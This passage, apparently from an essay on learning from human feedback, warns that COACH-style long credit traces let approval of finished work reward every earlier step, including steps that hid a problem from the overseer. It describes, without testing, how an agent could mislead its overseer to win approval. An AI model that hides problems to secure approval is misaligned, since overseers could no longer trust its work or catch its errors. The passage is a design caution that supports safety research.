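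Finally, designers should be wary of long credit traces. COACH's long trace let one expert reinforce a robot's whole trip with a single button press, which is convenient when the trainer has watched and understood the whole trip. But a long trace also gives the agent a reason to use early steps to secure later approval. If the trace covered a week-long task, approval of the finished work would reward every step that led to it, including any that hid a problem from the overseer. This follows from the formula for the trace, but nobody has tested long traces with an agent capable of misleading its overseer.
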